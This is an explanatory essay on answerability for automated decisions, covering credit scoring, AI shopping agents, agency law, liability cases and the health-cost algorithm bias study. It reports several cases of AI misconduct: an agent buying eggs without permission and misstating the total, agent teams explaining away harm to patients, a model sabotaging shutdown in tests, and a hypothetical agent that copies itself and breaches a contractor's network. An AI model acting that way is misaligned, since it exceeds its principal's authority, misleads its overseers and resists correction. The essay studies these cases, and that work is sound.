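# Answerability for automated decisions: explanation, justification and redress when a system acts for a principal

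## What answering for a decision involves

Answerability means having to account for one's conduct to someone who has the right to question and judge that account. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recounts that elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and win its vote of confidence. Answerability now matters in computing because people and organisations let software decide or act for them. Lenders let scoring models turn applicants down, and shoppers let AI agents (software that carries out tasks through its own sequence of actions) search the shops and pay. The person or organisation the software acts for is its principal. When something goes wrong, someone still has to explain what happened and why.

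### A refused loan and a dozen eggs

A lender turned down a loan application from a consumer in Germany who had a score of 85.96% from the credit reporting agency SCHUFA. In November 2025, according to the news site PPC Land, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA's generic description of scoring was not enough and that it had to explain to the consumer the specific factors and weights behind the score. The consumer could have asked either the lender or SCHUFA for an explanation. A lender in this position makes the decision but may know little more than the score. The agency is better placed to find out how the score arose, but it did not decide on the loan. Unless a rule settles which of them must explain, each can send the consumer to the other.

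In the second, smaller case, a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery in February 2025. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart. The eggs cost US$13.19, and a tip and fees brought the bill to about US$31, though Operator reported the total as US$19.68. The columnist, whose story the NZ Herald carried, had not told it to buy anything and learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and should have asked for confirmation first, and that the company was still examining why it sometimes failed to ask.

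Here the columnist was the principal and wanted an answer from OpenAI. But the order had gone through the columnist's own account, so a shop or card issuer with a question about it would ask the columnist. The same person can be owed an answer by one party and owe one to another.

### The relation and its stages

Most of this literature starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or an institution, such as a court. Sometimes the forum is also the principal, as when a parliament questions a minister to whom it has delegated power. Often it is not, as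 with a court, which did not appoint the people who appear before it.

Bovens argued that the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone imposes it, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He was replying to others who had argued that reporting and debate were enough for accountability. His definition uses the word "consequences" because "sanction" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain reparation for people. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that demands in AI policy documents for transparent or explainable systems have little effect unless someone can hold an organisation to account for failing to meet them.

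Bovens divides giving an account into three steps: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement, often with a sanction. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi discuss this alongside other schemes, including one by Rubenstein that begins earlier, with setting a standard. For automated decisions, that earlier step is too important to leave implicit. It also helps to separate judgement from consequences, since either can occur without the other. That gives four stages: someone sets a standard, a forum obtains an account, the forum judges the conduct, and consequences follow.

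The standard comes first because it determines what the account has to contain. If a lender's only standard is a low default rate, a table of default rates is a complete account, but it is no use to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues more generally that accountability mainly verifies compliance with principles people have already settled, and cannot supply those principles. He does allow that a forum can recognise flagrant wrongdoing without an agreed code, and that a series of accounts can help regulators write one. An early start also matters in practice because, as *Designing for Accountable Agents* points out, whoever may later have to give an account must decide beforehand what information to preserve.

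To judge a decision, a reviewer needs an account that addresses the point in dispute. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a case in which a user tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task, so a reviewer who has all three still cannot tell whether this agent went beyond this user's instruction.

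Consequences, the last stage, are just arbitrary losses if nobody has based them on a judgement. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) reports that banks treat an AI agent's mistaken purchase as one the user authorised, so the user can pay for it even if nobody has established what the agent did wrong. Consequences can also attach to the second stage alone. According to the privacy association IAPP, the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for breaching its transparency obligations over an automated refusal of a credit card. The fine was for failing to give the customer proper reasons, a separate issue from whether the customer should have had the card.

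The literature uses "answerability" in different senses. Some political scientists use it only for giving reasons and call the power to impose consequences "enforceability". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses "answerability" for the whole relation and treats it as present only when there is an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications. The narrower use makes it easier to describe a common failure, in which a lender gives an applicant full and honest reasons but the applicant has nobody to appeal to.

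### Two relations

When a system decides or acts for someone, the principal needs an account of what the system does, and the person affected needs an account from the principal. A lender, for example, needs to know what its scoring model is doing, and a shopper what the agent did, while a loan applicant needs an account from the lender. Lechterman, borrowing terms from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, separates "agent accountability", which people with delegated power owe to those who delegated it, from "forensic accountability", which concerns wrongs and the people who suffer them. He illustrates the difference with Grant and Keohane's finding that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

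A lender can be in the same position. It may monitor its model closely and know its error rates precisely, yet be unable to explain a decision to a particular applicant. But what it can tell applicants mostly depends on what it can learn about the model's decisions itself. Lechterman argues that a system that is not accountable to its designers and operators cannot realistically be accountable to anyone else. This seems right, because a lender that gets only a number from its model has nothing more to pass on.

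People disagree about whether software can itself be accountable. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the ordinary test and finds that too many present systems fail it. The test is whether a forum can request information from the system, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Lechterman reports a more permissive view from Floridi and Sanders, who hold that an artificial agent cannot be responsible for wrongdoing, because it lacks the relevant intentions, but can still be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This dispute matters little to the applicant or the shopper, since sanctioning the software would not compensate them. Deleting Operator, for example, would not have refunded the shopper for the eggs. They need a person or organisation that must answer for the decision, and the law identifies one through rules on agency and liability.

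A person can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats the principal of an AI agent as answerable, meaning that others can require her to explain and justify what the agent did on her behalf. She may be able to show that nothing was wrong or that she has an excuse. She is open to blame only if she can show neither.

### What the applicant might want

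A lender refuses a hypothetical applicant a loan because a model puts her chance of repaying at 0.86 and the lender requires 0.90. She has an explanation if the lender truthfully tells her that two late payments last year brought her below the threshold. A justification would show that late payments predict default among the lender's customers, that the lender may lawfully use them, and that 0.90 is a reasonable threshold. Recourse is her ability to get a better decision next time, for instance by paying every bill on time for a year and reapplying. Contestability is her ability to have this refusal reconsidered because it was wrong, for instance because the late payments belong to a stranger with the same name. She gets redress if the lender then grants the loan and reimburses the extra interest she paid elsewhere in the meantime.

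Recourse and contestability start from opposite assumptions, though people often confuse them because both may end with a rejected applicant getting her loan. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that someone seeking recourse takes the decision to be valid and looks for a way to change it, while someone contesting it presumes that it may be incorrect and looks for evidence against it. For example, recourse advice to pay bills on time doesn't help an applicant who always has.

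Recourse and a challenge also call for different information. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, observe that recourse needs facts about things people can change, such as work experience, whereas the strongest grounds for a challenge often concern things they cannot change, such as race or age. Recourse also assumes that the applicant and the organisation cooperate, but in a challenge the applicant has to find the error, and the organisation holding the relevant information may prefer that she not find it.

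### True explanations, unjustified decisions

An explanation states what caused a decision, and the cause may be a bad one. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a person whose credit application fails because she lives in a neighbourhood with high default rates. "You were refused because of your postcode" could be true, and if so, it gives her something to object to. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs and was screened out by personality tests. If he would have had an interview with a better score, that fact would support a case against the rejection rather than justify it, though Behm would still have to show that his illness lowered his score and that it had little bearing on the work.

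The formal scheme in Freiesleben and colleagues' paper helps show where a refusal can go wrong. Here *x* stands for the true facts about an applicant that the lender considers, *p(x)* for the true probability that someone with those facts repays, and *τ* for the lender's threshold. A lender that followed its own policy perfectly would approve whenever *p(x)* > *τ*. But the lender has only an estimate, *p̂*, learned from past data, and the facts on file, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes, so in practice it approves whenever *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*. An error in either the file or the estimate can lead to a wrong refusal, and a good explanation might expose it.

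A refusal can also be wrong in a way that no explanation of the model will reveal. Suppose the file and the estimate are both correct, and the applicant's probability of repaying is 0.86, below the lender's threshold of 0.90. Out of a hundred people like her, 86 would repay, but the lender, following its policy, refuses all hundred. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much risk a lender may fairly avoid by turning away reliable borrowers, and the person who chose the threshold can be asked to defend it.

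Justification is also possible without much explanation. A lender can test its model on past loans that were not used to build it and count the errors. If the test sample is large enough and future applicants resemble past ones, the count is a reliable estimate of how the model will perform in use, and nobody needs to understand how the model works to get it. Huang and Grote accept this as the standard route to what they call epistemic justification, but note that models which test well sometimes fail in use because the population has changed or because the model relies on an accidental feature of the data. A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing, and they cite the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs.

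How far a track record can justify a decision depends on the standard the decision must meet. Huang and Grote use "justification" for the use of a model across a whole population, but acknowledge Dishaw's opposing view that justifying a decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. If the standard is a maximum error rate, the track record may be enough justification. If the standard forbids refusing people because of their ethnic origin, a low error rate does not show compliance, since an accurate model can still rely on ethnic origin, so some evidence about what caused the refusals is also needed. Lechterman suggests that where precise explanation is essential to justifying a decision, as in criminal sentencing, it may be wiser to restrict the use of AI than to demand explanations from it.

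### Why the account is hard to give

Compare a lender that works from a manual. The manual says to refuse anyone with two late payments in the past year. Someone wrote that sentence, presumably for a reason, and a forum can read it, ask its author to defend it, and check whether the loan officer followed it. (The officer may have had other motives, of course. Huang and Grote note critics who think that demands for explanation hold algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions have ever met.)

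To fit a model to data, developers choose a type of model, a collection of past loans with known outcomes, and a procedure that adjusts the model's internal settings until its predictions match those outcomes well. They can answer for each of those choices, but the procedure neither uses nor produces a list of reasons for refusing people. In deep learning, the method behind the most advanced systems, the settings are innumerable, and Lechterman writes that what they mean and why the procedure arrived at them "may be virtually unknowable". Publishing everything does not necessarily help. He reports that when Reddit released the code that showed how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

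With AI agents, the difficulty arises even when someone has written the rule down. OpenAI required Operator to ask before buying, but when Operator clearly broke that rule, the company could not say at the time why. Operator's own report got even the price wrong. Someone therefore has to work out a fitted model's reasons afterwards, using a further method that can produce a plausible answer that is not the actual cause.

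## Who answers when a system acts for someone else

Anyone who wants an account of a decision first has to know whom to ask. When one person acts for another, agency law determines this by setting out what agents and principals owe each other and what outsiders can expect of both. American lawyers usually look up these rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary the American Law Institute published in 2006. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares them with what computer scientists have tried to build into AI agents.

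Under the Restatement, an agency relationship exists only if the principal and agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to this, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Riedl and Desai warn against equating the two. Agency law is still a good guide to what a principal gives up by using software instead of a person.

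### What a human agent owes

An agent's actual authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever the agent can reasonably take the request to include. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail, for example, may choose the carrier if the principal named none. In Riedl and Desai's version of this example, the principal allows up to $100 and wants the document to arrive by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service charges $75. An agent who has reason to doubt the Postal Service may choose UPS, although it costs more. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the principal's instructions and may have to pay the extra $50.

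Now suppose that the only 10 a.m. delivery costs $150 and that anything cheaper arrives at noon. The principal approved a delivery within both limits, so strictly the agent has authority for neither option. The deadline's importance does not authorize overspending, because the principal knew about the deadline when setting the cap. The agent should ask the principal or, if the principal cannot be reached, go by what the principal evidently wanted. For a birthday card, noon delivery under the cap is a reasonable reading. For a bid due by 10 a.m., noon delivery wastes the money, but an agent who spends $150 to meet the deadline risks the principal refusing to approve the expense afterwards.

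This reasoning also applies to software, because the test is how a reasonable person would read the instruction, and a forum can apply it without knowing what went on inside a model. But an AI agent has no money of its own, so the user bears the $50 loss unless the provider or the seller agrees to bear it. A human agent who might have to pay also has a reason to stop and ask. Software has to be built to do this, and Operator's purchase of the eggs showed that the safeguard can fail.

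Apparent authority protects outsiders. If a company gives someone the title of vice president and a matching business card, a supplier can hold the company to a contract that this person had no permission to sign. The company bears the risk because it created the appearance of authority. A user who gives an AI agent a logged-in account and a saved card creates a similar appearance, because those are all a shop normally checks. Riedl and Desai expect chargebacks, in which the bank reverses a card payment, to undo many mistaken purchases. That looks optimistic if, as Kiplinger reported, banks treat such purchases as authorised.

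Agency law also protects outsiders in a way that software cannot, by letting them sue a human agent who exceeded the principal's authority or never disclosed that there was a principal. Riedl and Desai mention bots that book restaurant tables to resell the reservations. When nobody turns up, the restaurant is left with an empty table and cannot pursue anyone unless it can trace the developer.

Loyalty means acting only for the principal's benefit. An agent sent to buy widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference. When the agent is software, the company that deploys it might profit instead. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive one because the deploying company has a deal with that seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. Companies can arrange this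 through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to users. Training seems unlikely to be enough when the deploying company writes the conflicting instruction, so a user would need a claim against that company, and the law on this is unsettled.

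The Restatement also requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the task, unless a stronger duty to someone else forbids it. The $425 offer and the discovery that no carrier can meet both limits are such facts. An AI agent can easily send a message, but to meet this duty it must also recognise which facts matter and report them correctly, which Operator failed to do when it gave the wrong total for the eggs.

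Finally, an agent must keep the principal's property separate and give the principal accounts of money received and paid out. This duty carries over best to AI agents, because the software around them can record every payment automatically. But the provider usually holds that record, so the user needs a right to see it. Accounts also cover only money and property, so even complete ones would show what Operator spent on the eggs but not why it bought them.

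### Courts look for a person or a company

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

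In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it understood to be the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, calling it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would hardly have worked for a human employee either, since companies ordinarily answer for what their staff tell customers.

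Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the tribunal did not need any to decide the case. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers reasonable care, that it had carelessly misled one of them, and that relying on the chatbot's answer had cost money. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. A forum can therefore hold a company to account without learning how its system works, at least when the wrong can be identified without that knowledge, as a false statement can. The decision does not bind other courts, and because it concerned a company's system misinforming a customer, it does not settle who answers when the customer's own AI agent makes the mistake.

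Discrimination is harder to see from outside, and the company that makes the software may not make the decision. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026), he says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him.

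Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, but the federal statutes against employment discrimination also cover an employer's agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley to pursue a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The theory is that the employers had delegated to Workday some of the work of rejecting applicants. Agency law usually makes a principal liable for what its agent did, but here it would make the agent liable as well. The agent would be the company, not its software, so there is no doubt that it could agree to act for someone else.

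The 2024 order let the claim proceed without finding that Workday was an agent or that it had discriminated. The case was still pending in June 2026, when the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims concern disability discrimination and California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd" because the argument would expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country.

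If Mobley's theory succeeds, applicants will be able to demand an account from the company that knows how the screening works, as well as from the employer. The employer may know as little about the screening as a lender who receives only a score knows about how it was calculated.

### Many hands

An automated system usually has contributors besides the vendor and its customers. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". She argued that when many people contribute to a computer system, the act that most obviously caused a harm may be far removed from the relevant decision. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) updates her argument. Nissenbaum had in mind companies where no one person is responsible for all the decisions, separate teams writing separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware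 that can fail. Machine learning adds the people who define the task, choose the data, pick the best of many trained models and monitor it in use. Developers also often start from another company's trained model, which itself had many contributors.

Four parties are involved when an applicant is refused a loan because their file contains a stranger's late payments. The data supplier matched the wrong person but never refused anyone a loan. The developer built a model that gives late payments a lot of weight, which may be sensible if the files are right. The lender that deployed the model chose the threshold and trusted the file. The firm that operates the system day to day saw an ordinary refusal. Each could truthfully point the applicant to another party, much as the lender and SCHUFA could each have pointed to the other.

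One option is to decide in advance which party must answer. Cooper and colleagues note that an accountable party need not have caused the harm. It may be the one with the money, the authority or the ability to explain. The applicant can then go to the lender, and the lender can pursue its suppliers. *Moffatt* worked this way, since the tribunal never asked who had built the chatbot.

The arrangement fails when the designated party cannot get an explanation either. Kun describes how the Houston school district rated teachers with a company's proprietary software and relied on the ratings for dismissals and pay rises. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced a rating. The teachers won in court, but only about a decade after the district introduced the software. A deployer that will have to answer for a system should therefore secure the right to information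 from its suppliers at the time of purchase. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing a harm back through the chain is a solvable technical challenge. They are probably right when the cause is a wrong file, but less obviously so when it is a subtle bias that several parties made worse.

### Teams of AI agents

The same problem now arises among AI agents that divide a task between them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, each agent or team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager, which split the work into eight modules, and eight coders, which could not message one another in the basic set-up.

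The researchers gave every team and every agent working alone two goals that no program could meet at once. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal required treating at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

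Teams mostly gave up more of the safety goal than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But capability does not reliably predict the gap. In a second task, which involved balancing views against misinformation in a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

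To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and mark whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams generally did less of each than single agents. When an agent in a team noticed the harm, it was also more likely to leave the problem alone or explain it away. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but the difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing. They call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help.

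The most reliable way to close the gap was to combine a written safety specification with a safety lead. The lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Three other measures did not reliably close the gap: telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety, sending all concerns to the manager, and having the agents review each other's work. Similarly, when teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised their ethics scores above the single agent's for one of the models.

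There are reasons to be cautious about the explanation. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which might have made it more likely to mark neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support each mark with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The study also uses the single agent's trade-off as the standard, which a hospital more worried about cost might not accept, and all the models came from one company. Still, the practical advice takes little effort to follow, and people who run organisations would recognise it. It also gives a forum a starting point for its questions when a team has caused harm. Because the safety lead is software, a person or company still has to answer for what it missed.

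### Could the AI itself answer?

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that holding people to account will not be enough. They want AI agents to have both a "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human principal, and a "thick" identity, which divides AI systems into lasting units with stable goals so that the law can penalise the unit that misbehaved. They want both for the same reason that the law can punish an employee as well as an employer. If a Wal-Mart employee commits murder, the company may have had no way of foreseeing it, but the employee could have chosen not to do it. Similarly, a careful user may be unable to predict or supervise everything an AI agent does.

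It is hard to count the AI agents that could be held responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents has used a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents no longer exist. The article uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the count matters. If Anna always gets the blame, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves nothing. A sanction works only if it falls on everyone who shares the goal, and it is hard to tell from outside which copies of a program share one.

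Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it would act only through a digital certificate. A public registry would list its owners and the limits on each AI agent's authority, such as a $10,000 cap on what the agent can commit the company to. A seller could check the limit before accepting an order, which would remove most of the gap between actual and apparent authority. These public limits are the most attractive part of the proposal, and they need only thin identity. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems as legal objects tied to identified people or companies, which would provide much of the same benefit. They note that existing technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to use a resource, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

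An AI with no assets cannot compensate anyone, and the A-corp is meant to solve that too. Arbel and colleagues reason that AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the AIs in charge of an A-corp would guard its assets, share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and avoid harms that led to damages. Badly run A-corps would go broke. This is a forecast about a market that does not exist yet. An owner could also give an A-corp very little money, leaving little for the victims of a serious accident. Arbel and colleagues accept that a stranger hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check whom they were dealing with, and they want compulsory registration partly for that reason. But registration only identifies the owner. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has gone further and called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for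 crime.

The A-corp is one form of legal personhood. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, whether or not the recipient is conscious. Its model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. The paper would allow something similar against an AI agent that earns enough to cover its own server costs and keeps running after its owner has died, since there may be nobody else to pursue. This remedy would probably work less well against software than against a ship. Seizing a ship stops it from sailing and gives the court something valuable to sell, but seizing one copy of a program leaves the others running and may yield nothing worth selling, so the claimant would have to hope that the agent had money.

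Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty could influence an AI even if it feels no fear or pain, because a system that pursues goals will change course when a route becomes less favorable to them. They offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. That makes some response plausible, but it might not be the one lawmakers intend. The article cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers told them they would never run again. Threatening to delete an AI agent might therefore lead it to evade the court.

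For Kun, sanctions are meant to improve future conduct, and the last step in his scheme is an update to the AI. A developer can make that update directly, whether or not the AI responds to penalties, so it makes sense to put the pressure on the developer. Developers cannot yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend, as Arbel and colleagues would reply, but that is at least as much a reason to hold developers to account for what they release.

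Another group of proposals concerns duties, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) includes two of them in its review of the field. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues for designing AI agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. Lior (2020) draws an analogy with the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. A duty to obey the law would give a forum a clear standard for judging an AI agent's conduct, but somebody would still have to check whether the agent met it and pay when it did not. Lior's analogy is more useful to a victim because it addresses who is liable.

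Cooper and colleagues object to blaming the system at all. They recall Nissenbaum's comparison with a bullet, which plays a part in causing a death but intends nothing, and her warning that people who find a fault in the computer tend to overlook the humans involved. Arbel and colleagues would keep an A-corp's owners answerable for harms they could reasonably have prevented. An owner might object that nobody could have predicted what the AI agent did. Blycha and colleagues answer this well. They argue that AI agents have exceeded their instructions often enough that anyone deploying one should expect this kind of harm, even if they can't foresee the details.

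Kun asks in his title whether AI can be accountable, and he has the forum question "a responsible party" about the AI. An AI agent can supply some of the information and can be what changes, but the responsible party must be someone who can be made to reply and to pay, which for now means a person or a company.

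## Setting standards and keeping records

A lender that has to answer for a refusal might reply that the applicant's score was too low. To judge that reply, a forum needs to know what score the lender required and when it set that threshold. Suppose the applicant scored 0.86 and the threshold was 0.90. A threshold set last year would rule out everyone with her score, but if the lender set it after reading her file, it would not be a real test, because the lender could have picked whatever number gave the result it wanted.

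Williams and colleagues list "By which standards?" among the questions any accountability arrangement has to answer, and Cooper and colleagues treat standards of care as a baseline for evaluating deviations. Setting the standard beforehand also protects whoever has to answer, since nobody can follow a rule that does not exist yet. The standard need not be detailed. The tribunal in the Air Canada case applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, which long predates chatbots. But a vaguer standard leaves more for the forum to fill in while it judges and makes it harder for the company to know in advance what is required.

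### From the law to the threshold

An automated decision has standards at several levels, usually set by different people. In lending, a legislature forbids refusals based on ethnic origin. Within that limit, the lender's directors adopt a policy, say of lending to people who will repay. A data scientist cannot train a model on "will repay", so they have to choose a target (the outcome the model learns to predict) that past records contain, such as whether a borrower missed three payments in a row within two years. Finally, someone chooses the threshold that turns a score into a decision.

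The threshold reflects a business judgement about how much a default costs relative to what a repaid loan earns. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender *g* and a default costs it *l*. Lending to someone who repays with probability *p* breaks even when *pg* = (1 − *p*)*l*, which gives *p* = *l* / (*g* + *l*). A threshold of 0.90 therefore makes sense if a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns. If it costs only five times as much, the break-even point is about 0.83, and the applicant with 0.86 should have had her loan. A lender that wants to defend 0.90 must be able to produce the figures it is based on.

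Each level should carry out the one above it, but an outside vendor may set the lower levels. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) imagines a company whose software influences high-stakes government decisions. The company's chief executive has the software follow principles that are ethically and economically sounder than the ones the government asked for. The public is better off, but the officials who answer to the public are defending a policy they did not choose. The paper concludes that if the public can demand answers from the administrator but not the developer, it has answerability only in form. To avoid this, a principal has to approve the target and the threshold as well as the purchase.

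An AI agent's mandate sets out which actions it may take, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on rules that a program can check against a record, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Operator broke a rule of this kind when it bought the eggs. Checking such a rule can have three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or nobody can tell because the record lacks a necessary field. If the log has no field for approvals, logging more of other events will not show whether a purchase was approved. Nian and colleagues prove this formally and admit that it "is not a deep result". It means that people have to write the mandate before they design the log.

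Checkable rules can also fail to capture what the user wanted. A shopper who wants to avoid expensive surprises might use an AI agent that must ask before any purchase over $50. If the agent buys ten things at $49 each without asking, the log will show that it followed the rule. A similar mismatch between a policy and a model's target is harder to see, because the target is a column of data that the people affected never hear about.

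### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems and insurers used to select patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that algorithms of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims to do this and did not use race.

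The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It sent the cases of those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patents between 2013 and 2015 and linked their scores to later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. At the same score, Black patients were also sicker by measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

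The researchers estimated the effect on selection by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did, however, predict costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median). But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, to distrust and to doctors' biases. Because the algorithm predicted spending accurately, this gap in costs made Black patients appear to need less care than equally sick white patients.

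The researchers then trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target reduced accuracy only slightly. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending with the total-cost model and 12.1% with the chronic-conditions model, while its share of active chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%.

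The doctors who reviewed the referrals corrected only a small part of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on October 25, 2019. According to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review, they told the company to prove that the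 algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes their objection that relying on past spending favoured white patients, who had had better access to care. A later federal rule bans discrimination by AI-based clinical decision tools and required compliance by May 2025, but *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) describes its enforcement as politically uncertain.

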